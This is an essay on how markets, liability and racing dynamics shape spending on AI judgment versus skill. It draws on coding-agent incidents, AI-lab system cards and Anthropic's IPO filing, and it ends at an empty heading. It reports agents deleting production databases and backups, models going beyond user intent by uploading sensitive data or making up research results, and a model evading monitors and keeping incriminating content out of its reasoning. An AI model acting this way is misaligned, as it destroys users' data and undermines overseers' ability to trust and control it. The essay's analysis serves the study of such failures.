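# Funding and market incentives for better judgment in AI

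## What it means to pay for judgment separately from skill

Improving an artificial intelligence (AI) system's skill costs money, and so does improving its judgment. Skill is the ability to complete a specified task, such as writing working code, regardless of side effects. Judgment is the ability to foresee the consequences of an action, gauge its own certainty, and decline or ask when the risk is too high. A buyer who pays for skill may also get some judgment, but not necessarily enough, and better judgment would often protect people who don't pay for the system.

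A database migration shows the difference between skill and judgment. A migration changes the structure of a database, for instance by splitting one table into two, and a coding agent (an AI model that runs commands and edits files on a computer) can write and run one in minutes. Suppose two agents get the same request and write the same correct script, but the customer's only backup is on a storage volume that the script will erase. One agent runs the script. The other checks where the backup is, sees that the script would erase it, and asks before continuing. The agents are equally skilled, since either can do the job as the customer described it, but the second showed better judgment.

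Something similar happened to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder says a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to the cloud provider, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported. The outage lasted 30 hours.

A smaller accident in July 2026, which the developer of a personal website described on Reddit, shows more of the mechanism. The developer had given Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, direct access to the site's live database and permission to run commands. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells how the agent ran a command meant for a scratch database but gave it the address of the live one. The tool emptied all 22 tables and then rebuilt the database step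 by step from an outdated set of instructions, which failed to recreate two of the tables. Minutes later the agent stopped and reported the damage. Backups and copies held elsewhere saved most of the data.

This could be called a lapse of skill, since an engineer who knew the tool well would not have made the mistake. The line between skill and judgment does depend on how the job is worded. If the instruction had included "and lose no data", the agent would have failed at the task itself. But nobody can list everything worth protecting in a specification, and judgment matters most for what the specification leaves out.

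### Three things money could buy

A funder could target at least three parts of judgment. The first is calibration, which means that an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the databases it labels disposable with 95 per cent confidence, about 95 in 100 should be disposable. The second is predicting what an action will cause, such as that a tool will empty any database it is given. The third is willingness to hold back, which is separate because an agent can have well-calibrated doubts, predict the loss correctly, and still run the command.

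An agent should stop and ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the resulting loss and *c* is the loss from stopping to ask. Suppose an action has a 2 per cent chance of wiping a live database, which would lose 30 working hours, and asking would take five minutes of the user's time. The expected loss is 0.02 × 30 hours, or 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. A badly calibrated agent gets *p* wrong, one that predicts badly leaves *L* out of the calculation, and one that training has pushed too hard towards finishing ignores the result.

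OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has already spent money on training its coding models in a narrow kind of restraint. The models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). So the company added a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good behaviour. It rewarded the model for not undoing those edits, and built a new test of whether a model preserves a user's changes. The training targets one kind of mistake, and it is unclear how much it helps a model foresee harm in general.

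An agent that did nothing would get full marks on a test that only measured whether it avoided damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) addresses this by reporting two scores, one for avoiding overwrites and one for completing a challenging task without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its family, scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on avoiding overwrites and matched it on completing the task without them.

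### What "differential" adds

A stronger model usually has better knowledge of database tools, so some improvement in foresight will come with the next release anyway. A funder who pays for that part gets nothing extra. Differential judgment is the improvement in judgment beyond what comes with a given rise in task skill. One could measure it by comparing two agents that complete the same share of jobs and counting how often each does damage while doing them.

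OpenAI's recent models suggest that more skill does not reliably bring better judgment. Thezvi reported in *GPT-5.6*, with some doubt about how much the result indicates, that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92 per cent on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did, although it described the absolute rates as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the figure at about 1 in 400 tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees. The count covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to overeagerness to complete the task. If that is right, some of what makes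 a model finish more jobs also makes it worse at stopping. The combined overwriting score also held steady while conduct in general slipped, as one would expect if the training had taught a specific habit.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so it seems to have paid for at least part of the improvement deliberately. How large a part is hard to say, because some of the drop in flags may come from missed detections. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed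 it to.

### Understanding and building

The idea of pushing one kind of AI progress ahead of another also appears in work on "AI for epistemics", which Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* defines as AI-powered tools and services that help people work out what is true. The most detailed case for this from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Finnveden compares how useful AI is for understanding and predicting the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) with how useful it is for building new technologies (coding, AI research, biological research and robotics). He suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for AI to be strong at understanding relative to building, because he fears that new technologies will cause accidents or reach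 the wrong people, and better understanding could reduce that risk.

This distinction differs from the one between judgment and skill. An agent that foresees the loss of a backup is using understanding in the middle of a building job. Finnveden's examples also leave out restraint, and an AI could forecast superbly without ever holding back. His distinction does cover predicting consequences, especially at the scale of whole societies.

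He gives four reasons to think that the two can advance separately:

- **Feedback.** Building usually has better feedback loops. A program runs or crashes within seconds, while a forecast about a treaty may wait years for its answer.
- **Mathematical models.** Builders can more easily make accurate and precise models, and get more help from them. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge; no comparable formula gives the effect of a sanctions policy.
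- **Modularity.** A specialist can often improve one component of a technology and ignore the rest. Understanding depends more on combining messy evidence from many fields.
- **Politics.** Questions about policy tempt people to believe what suits their side, so whoever works on them has to correct for political bias more often than an engineer does.

Finnveden gives most weight to feedback and mathematics because they determine which strategies can work. With good feedback, a developer can generate many plausible ideas and keep whichever one succeeds. With good mathematics, a theory is fairly easy to check once someone has produced it. Without either, people have to rely on imprecise reasoning and on intuition formed from few examples, and that reasoning has to be good enough to trust before anyone sees the outcome.

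Finnveden admits exceptions to all four reasons. Feedback can be slow for builders, since a new drug can take years of trials, and fast for forecasters, who can check a prediction about tomorrow's newspaper within a day. Epidemiologists have workable equations. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the cloud provider let one call delete both, so the job was less modular than it looked. Politics also affects vaccine research. Finnveden claims only that the differences hold often enough to affect which methods work best, and that this may leave some room to advance one side over the other. That seems right to me as a claim about tendencies, but it gives funders no guarantee about any particular project, and general progress may overtake some projects.

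There is some reason to hurry because, as Finnveden notes in Forethought's earlier *Project ideas* (2024), nobody knows whether AI will become able to analyse a given danger before or after it becomes able to cause it. He would especially value forecasts conditional on events people can affect. He also prefers work that helps people draw out what a model can already do over work that adds to its hidden abilities, since a misaligned model could use abilities people can't access for its own ends.

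### What a forecast score captures

Buyers prefer to pay for things they can check, and skill is easier to check than judgment. Forethought observes that it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether someone has correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. For ordinary forecasts, though, the Brier score is a good measure. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

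The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score measures calibration together with some of the ability to predict. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A rival who gives 90 per cent on the days when it rains and 10 per cent on the others scores a better 0.01, despite being slightly underconfident.

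A forecasting score measures much less of the judgment that would have saved a database. Every question counts the same, whether a typo or a company's records are at stake. Rare disasters barely affect the score: a forecaster who answers zero for a danger with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 scores, on average, only one millionth of a point worse than one who gives the exact chance. An agent that never considers the backup makes no forecast about it, so there is nothing to score. And an agent that correctly gives a 30 per cent chance of data loss, then runs the command anyway, still scores well, so measuring willingness to hold back requires testing what agents do.

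### Who might pay

Even a perfect measure of judgment would not determine who has a reason to pay for it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the harm to drivers who lose their bookings when a rental company's supplier loses its database. A public good, such as a published forecast of a shared danger, is something everyone can use whether or not they paid, so too few people pay for it.

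Customers whose own data is at risk, and the AI companies that sell to them, have the most direct reason to pay for judgment. Users and test makers spend less on it, but their ratings and scores give companies a training target. Insurers, courts and governments can put a price on harm to outsiders. Philanthropists can fund public goods that no single customer would buy. Traders buy forecasts because being right earns them money.

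## Why a private buyer pays for some caution and not enough

An AI company, or a firm that uses its models, can pay for precautions such as a check for backups, a week of extra testing, or training that rewards a model for asking first. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and cuts the chance of a loss *L* by *d*. On average it prevents *d* × *L* of damage, so society gains if *c* is less than *d* × *L*. But the buyer bears only a share *s* of the loss, so the buyer gains only if *c* is less than *s* × *d* × *L*.

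The two rules agree when the buyer's own property is at stake. Suppose a firm would lose $200,000 if an agent destroyed its data, and a precaution lowers the chance of this by one percentage point. The firm bears the whole loss, so *s* is 1 and the precaution is worth 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,000. The firm should buy it at any price below that, and no subsidy is needed.

Now suppose the possible loss is $1 billion, all of it falls on outsiders, and the precaution lowers its chance by 1 in 100,000. Society should be willing to pay up to $10,000. But a firm that can lose at most $10 million bears at most 1 per cent of the damage, so the precaution is worth at most $100 to it. If the price is $1,000, the firm declines and society misses an expected gain of $9,000. Society loses out in this way whenever the price is between $100 and $10,000.

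Many accidents fall between these two cases. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental businesses that relied on it also suffered. But PocketOS's own loss was probably large enough to justify a cheap backup check, a kind of protection that outsiders get for free.

Some caution also saves the firm money in ordinary use. If the $1,000 precaution saves the firm $950 of its own wasted work, its net cost is $50, which is less than the $100 benefit, so the firm will buy it. An agent that checks it has the right database before deleting the contents is safer for strangers and more useful to its owner. This incentive works well for preventing small, frequent mistakes, but badly for delaying a release or refusing a profitable job, which ordinarily bring the firm no benefit.

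If the rule is right, customers and developers should pay well for judgment that protects the customer's own data, money and time, and much less for judgment about rare harm to strangers, unless the same judgment protects both. Heavy spending on strangers' safety with no law, publicity or product benefit behind it would be evidence against the rule. Such spending is conceivable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats AI companies as pure profit-seekers only as a kind of worst case, because the people who run, fund and staff them also care about harm.

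### When the loss is bigger than the firm

Economists who study law call the effect of the $10 million limit "the judgment proof problem". Shavell (1986), in a paper of that name, analysed people and firms that cannot pay everything a court orders them to pay. "Judgment" here means the court's award, not an AI system's judgment. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because the court can't collect more. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

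In the model, a firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), with diminishing returns. If an accident causes a loss of *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. A risk-neutral firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. The firm stops adding care when another dollar would reduce the chance of an accident by less than 1/*y*, but society would benefit from more care until the reduction fell to 1/*L*. If an accident would cause $1 billion in losses and the firm has $10 million in assets, the firm stops when another dollar reduces the chance by less than 1 in 10 million, although spending more would benefit society until the reduction fell to 1 in 1 billion.

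The limit also affects whether the firm takes the risk at all. Suppose a deployment earns $50,000 and carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of the $1 billion loss. The expected damage is $100,000, but the firm expects to pay only $1,000 of it, so it deploys when it shouldn't.

Three of the model's assumptions matter for AI, and one is the legal rule. The calculation above uses strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 5,000 without the $1,000 precaution, and a court would count that precaution as due care. If the firm skips it, its expected payment is $2,000. Buying it removes that liability, so the firm buys it. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the expected payment by only $100. But the stronger incentive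 depends on the court knowing what due care looks like for an AI system.

Shavell also assumes that taking care doesn't reduce the firm's assets. But testing an AI system takes staff and computing, and victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on testing. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care does reduce assets, the ranking of the two rules reverses, and strict liability produces more care than negligence. This weakens the case for negligence as the better incentive. The basic shortfall in care depends much less on Shavell's assumption, since $1,000 is a tiny part of $10 million.

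The model's last assumption is that all accidents cost the same. Real accidents vary, and a firm bears the full cost of those it can afford. A precaution it buys against $50,000 accidents may also prevent some $1 billion ones, so where small and large accidents have the same causes, the model probably overstates how much firms neglect precautions.

Leading AI companies aren't small, and one with $50 billion to lose could pay the whole $1 billion. That would raise *s* from 1 per cent to 100 per cent and make the precaution worth the full $10,000 to the company, but only if victims can trace the harm and win in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never caught. If victims could prove their case one time in ten, even the $50 billion company would value the precaution at only $1,000. Askell and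 colleagues give reasons to expect this difficulty with AI. They note that some harms, such as reduced trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and that future generations can't penalise anyone. The company also couldn't pay in full for a catastrophe that caused more than $50 billion of harm.

Shavell's argument implies that firms with more assets take more care. Start-ups and small users of AI would take less care than large companies facing the same risk, and firms with almost no assets would take almost none. Even the largest company would give no more weight to a disaster that cost ten times its assets than to one that cost all of them. Minimum asset rules and compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that they may also shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

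A firm that bears only part of the harm is not necessarily too bold, because it also keeps only part of the benefit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a monopolist deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. They find that its incentives match society's when the ratio of outside harm to the firm's liability equals the ratio of consumers' gain to the firm's profit. In the $1 billion case, outsiders bear $99 for every $1 the firm can lose, so consumers would have to gain $99 for every $1 of profit. A cheap and very useful tool might come close to that ratio. That could justify releasing the tool, but not skipping the $1,000 precaution, because the precaution does not change what consumers gain.

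### When customers cannot see the caution

The firm with $200,000 of data would pay up to $2,000 for caution, but only if it can tell a cautious agent from a reckless one. It can test skill in an afternoon by giving each agent some jobs, but testing for rare behaviour takes far longer. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent causes a certain kind of accident in fewer than 1 run in 100,000, the firm needs about 300,000 runs without one. At 100 runs a day, that takes more than eight years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

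Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can shut down a market. In a dollar version of his example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much, so every car should change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars have the same price. At $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. At $750, the average car on offer is worth $375 to its owner and about $560 to a buyer, so nobody pays that either. The same happens at every price, so no cars sell.

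AI models do sell, because customers can see much of what they are paying for. But Akerlof's argument still applies to the quality they can't see, because careless developers share the reward for it with careful ones. Imagine ten developers, one of which spends $1,000 per customer on caution worth $2,000 to that customer. If customers know only that one of the ten is careful, they will pay any of them an extra $200, one tenth of $2,000. The careful developer gets back $200 of its $1,000, and the other nine each collect $200 without spending anything on caution. Caution that would benefit both sides therefore goes unbought, even when only the customer bears the loss.

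The comparison with used cars is imperfect because a car's owner knows its faults, while an AI developer may not know its model's. A developer that monitors a million runs a day would see about ten accidents a day of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 runs, so it would know more about them than any customer. But both the developer and its customers may be guessing about the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Akerlof notes that a market can still work when buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality, so this shared uncertainty need not cause the collapse he describes. A developer that spends money to reduce such a risk still has trouble proving that it has done so, however, and Askell and colleagues add that an overconfident company may not see the need to reduce it.

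Akerlof also describes institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, which can be a strong incentive for the seller. If a customer pays a developer $50,000 a year and would otherwise stay for ten years, an accident that drives the customer away costs the developer $500,000 in sales, more than the $200,000 of data the customer lost. Reducing the risk of that accident by one percentage point is therefore worth $5,000 to the developer, less the cost of serving the customer. News of one accident can also warn thousands of other customers, who then don't need 300,000 runs of their own.

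Reputation encourages caution only when people can see a failure, trace it to the right product and survive it. A customer may blame its own instructions or the cloud provider, and the people harmed may not be customers who can take their business elsewhere. Askell and colleagues point out that learning from accidents after release works poorly when the first accident could be irreversible.

We should therefore expect customers to pay a premium for caution where they can check it quickly, or where accidents are common enough to damage a product's reputation. We should also expect developers to invest more in visible restraint, such as asking before a deletion, than in good behaviour in situations nobody has tested. The premium should grow when someone publishes a credible measurement of behaviour that customers couldn't see before. If customers already paid well for caution they could not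 check, that would count against the argument.

### When developers race

Competition makes caution more expensive, which raises *c* in the buyer's rule. If two weeks of testing lowers a developer's chance of winning a $1 billion market by one percentage point, the testing costs the developer an expected $10 million on top of wages and computing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each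 loser, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when safety equals μ/(*en*). If that formula gives 1 or more, teams choose complete safety.

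With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, while five teams choose one fifth and the chance is 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety. A higher μ also helps, since a team then gains less by cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely. For two teams with μ and *e* at 1, the formulas give a two-in-three chance of disaster, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's.

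The teams cut safety even though a disaster leaves them with nothing, whereas the firm in Shavell's argument escapes most of the damage. Making developers pay for harm might therefore not be enough.

The model has a single finish line, and the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a team (a state, in their version) sometimes wins with a lower score. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They also qualified the finding about knowledge. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Unless small leads decide the race, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than each side knowing only its own.

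The main dispute is over how much a lead in AI is worth. Choi and colleagues expect early entrants to benefit from user data, from using their own models to build better ones, and from customers' reluctance to switch. An article in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy advances, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would protect a leader. Late entrants have advantages too. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm may wait to see whether its rival's system proves safe, and sometimes too few firms enter early. Askell and colleagues accept that firms would be less likely to cut back on safety if the first-mover advantage were weak, but note that a race without an end could still reward speed.

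*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

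Firms can also respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If the leader gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. With one set of values from the paper, the outcome depends on a measure of the hazard. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either racing or a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. At 0.9, for example, a leader whose rival will never wait earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, although both firms would do better at the safe pace. Above 1, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival doesn't.

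Firms can hold back without a regulator if the danger to themselves is large enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues, without a formal model, that racing is against the racer's own interest and makes rivals more likely to race. Secrecy makes holding back harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms hide new models until they deploy them, a firm that moves faster than the safe pace can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

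Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of wanting to win from the effect of failing to count harm to others. In the model, three labs that each count only their own share of the danger their speed creates get through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 per cent. The desire to win explains about 65 per cent of that difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed. Its share is 44 per cent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

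These figures are illustrative. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest is strong. Its more useful finding here is that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if all of them had slowed.

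*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did the players' taste for risk. People were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, and players who were behind played unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The researchers had not planned those last comparisons, and the effect of position was statistically weak. The players bore their own risks, so the experiment is evidence about competitive pressure but not about harm to others.

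Drug companies also gain by being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. That suggests a way to tell whether the main problem in AI is the race or the limit on what a firm can lose. If it is the race, a developer's caution should fall when a rival draws close, however rich the developer is, and recover when a rule binds its rivals too. If it is the limit on losses, caution should depend on the firm's assets and change little when a rival appears.

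## What customers and AI companies spend their money on

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a detailed record of what customers buy from an AI company. A US company files an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public, and must use it to tell investors where its money comes from and what could go wrong. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The accounts divide that revenue into usage charges and subscriptions, so customers pay for an agent's caution as part of the price of its work, not separately.

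### Paying by the amount of work

Usage charges brought in $13.1 billion in the half-year and subscriptions $3.2 billion, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Usage charges are based on how much text the models read and write, so longer jobs cost more.

Coding agents account for some of the heaviest use. In the third quarter, people on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This comparison overstates the typical gap because it sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average non-user.

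An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth and said its annual sales rate was more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total annual sales rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*), so Claude Code's share in February was probably between 5 and 28 per cent. Coding's total share was higher, because other companies' coding tools also run on Claude.

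AI developers that charge by use earn more from some kinds of caution than others. Suppose an agent's database migration costs the customer $2, and looking for backups first adds 10 cents. The check protects the data and also earns the developer money. If the agent instead stops and waits two hours for an answer, it earns the developer nothing in that time. This matters less while computing is scarce, because the developer can sell the idle capacity to someone else. Anthropic told investors that it has sometimes wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply.

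Customers can also leave quickly, since many have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* puts third-quarter revenue at just under $17 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion. The five therefore spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. A precaution that lowered the chance of losing one of them by one percentage point would protect about $17 million of sales over nine months, before the cost of serving the customer.

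Customers of that size can notice rare accidents that a small firm can't. At $10 a job, $1.7 billion buys 170 million jobs, so an accident that happens once in 100,000 jobs would happen about 1,700 times. If the developer then fixed the fault in the model itself, smaller customers would benefit too. The argument that buyers can't check for rare accidents is therefore weaker for a market with a few very large buyers than for one made up of firms like PocketOS.

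Accidents don't seem to have driven much business away so far. Anthropic's existing business customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the filing. But these customers may be putting up with accidents because the value of the work far outweighs the damage.

### What buyers say they want

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) summarises two reasons Anthropic gives investors for why businesses choose Claude: it follows written rules about safety and honesty, and its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, costs customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. Customers can check the saving against their own bills within weeks, which is easier than checking whether Claude follows its rules. Anthropic is describing the appeal of its own product, so its account is better evidence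 of what it thinks buyers want to hear than of what they want.

Buyers' public complaints have been mostly about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies shocked by their AI bills and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling concern over cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 per cent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. This result doesn't show how much buyers would pay for an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

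Even a buyer who cares only about cost has a reason to care about reliability. If an agent charges $6 a job, fails one time in five, and each failure takes $60 of staff time to repair, its average cost is $6 + $12, or $18 a job. An agent that charges $10 and fails one time in 20 costs $13 on average. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $200,000 of the customer's own data adds $2 to the cost of a job, if the customer knows about it. An equal risk to a stranger adds nothing to the customer's cost unless the stranger can make the customer pay.

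The largest companies have less reason to choose an AI agent by its price. About half of the Fortune 500, the biggest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and these customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter, according to Fried. If a company spends 0.1 per cent of its annual budget on AI, one mistake that costs 1 per cent of that budget would cancel out the savings from using a free agent for ten years. The company should be willing to pay double for an agent that is noticeably less likely to make such a mistake.

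Anthropic tells investors about the doubts that might deter such buyers. Rijo lists confident wrong answers, changing limits on use, and the retirement of older models. The first is poor calibration. A customer who has to verify every answer saves little by asking, so calibration has commercial value even though AI companies don't bill for it separately.

### Who checks the agent

Coding agents commonly ask the user's permission before running a command, and users can often approve requests in bulk or turn them off. Doing so can be a sensible response to badly chosen questions, so it doesn't prove that users don't want caution.

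Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read properly, or 50 minutes in total. If one request in 100,000 would destroy 30 hours of work, reading a request saves about one second on average, so the user is right to approve requests without reading them. If the agent asked only about commands with a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying that work, reading each request would save 108 seconds on average, and the user should read them all. So a high approval rate may show that the agent is bad at choosing when to ask, and that users would value one that chose better. Users also have little reason to count harm to other people, so they may skip some requests that would be worth reading if that harm were counted.

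Human review will probably become less practical as agents take on longer jobs. Anthropic wants Claude to handle assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once. According to Franzen, it warns investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of such systems. It also says it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, and whether the limits on liability in its contracts would hold. A customer that gives an agent a week of unsupervised work is relying on it to stop when it should. A developer that wants to sell such work therefore has to give its agents better judgment as well as skill, at least where mistakes would hurt the customer.

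### What developers buy for training

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, and another $3.15 billion on staff. According to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026), each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, including training new models, brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the quarter to June 2026. These figures are averages, so they don't show what one more dollar of training would earn or how much of the return came from better judgment. They do show that producing models people will pay to use has become profitable, which explains why developers keep buying whatever makes a model finish more jobs.

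AI companies buy practice material for their models. Reinforcement learning requires a task, an environment where the model can attempt it (such as a copy of a database and the tools to change it), and a grader that scores each attempt. An expert can write the task once, and a program can grade thousands of attempts. For example, if the task is to write a script that splits one database table into two, the grader runs the script and checks that both tables exist and every row is intact.

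A task that teaches foresight takes more work to build. For example, its author might have to put the only backup on a volume that a script will erase, leave this out of the instructions, and have the grader check whether the backup survived. A model trained only on traps like this might learn to ask before every command, so the author also needs similar tasks where nothing is at risk and asking lowers the score. The author has to think of each danger separately, because a model that learns to protect backups may still send a customer list to the wrong address.

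Scoring also affects whether a model learns to ask before acting. If a grader gives 1 for a finished job and 0 for anything else, a model that stops to ask scores no better than one that fails. Suppose the developer still gives 1 for a finished job, but gives 0.9 for asking, whether or not the job could have gone ahead, and −10 for erasing the backup. If the chance of erasing it is *p*, running the script scores (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10), or 1 − 11*p*, on average. This is less than the 0.9 for asking when *p* is above about 0.9 per cent. The model therefore learns to ask when the chance is 2 per cent, because running the script scores 0.78 on average, but to continue when the chance is 0.5 per cent, because running it scores 0.945.

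This training score applies the rule for when to ask, *p* × *L* > *c*, with *L* set to 11 and *c* to 0.1. Someone has to choose those two numbers for every kind of loss the model might cause, whereas in an ordinary coding task the customer's request already determines what counts as success. OpenAI paid for a task of the harder kind, in which a simulated user kept making conflicting edits while the model worked. That task targeted a loss that coding customers would notice immediately.

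### Judgment that saves developers money

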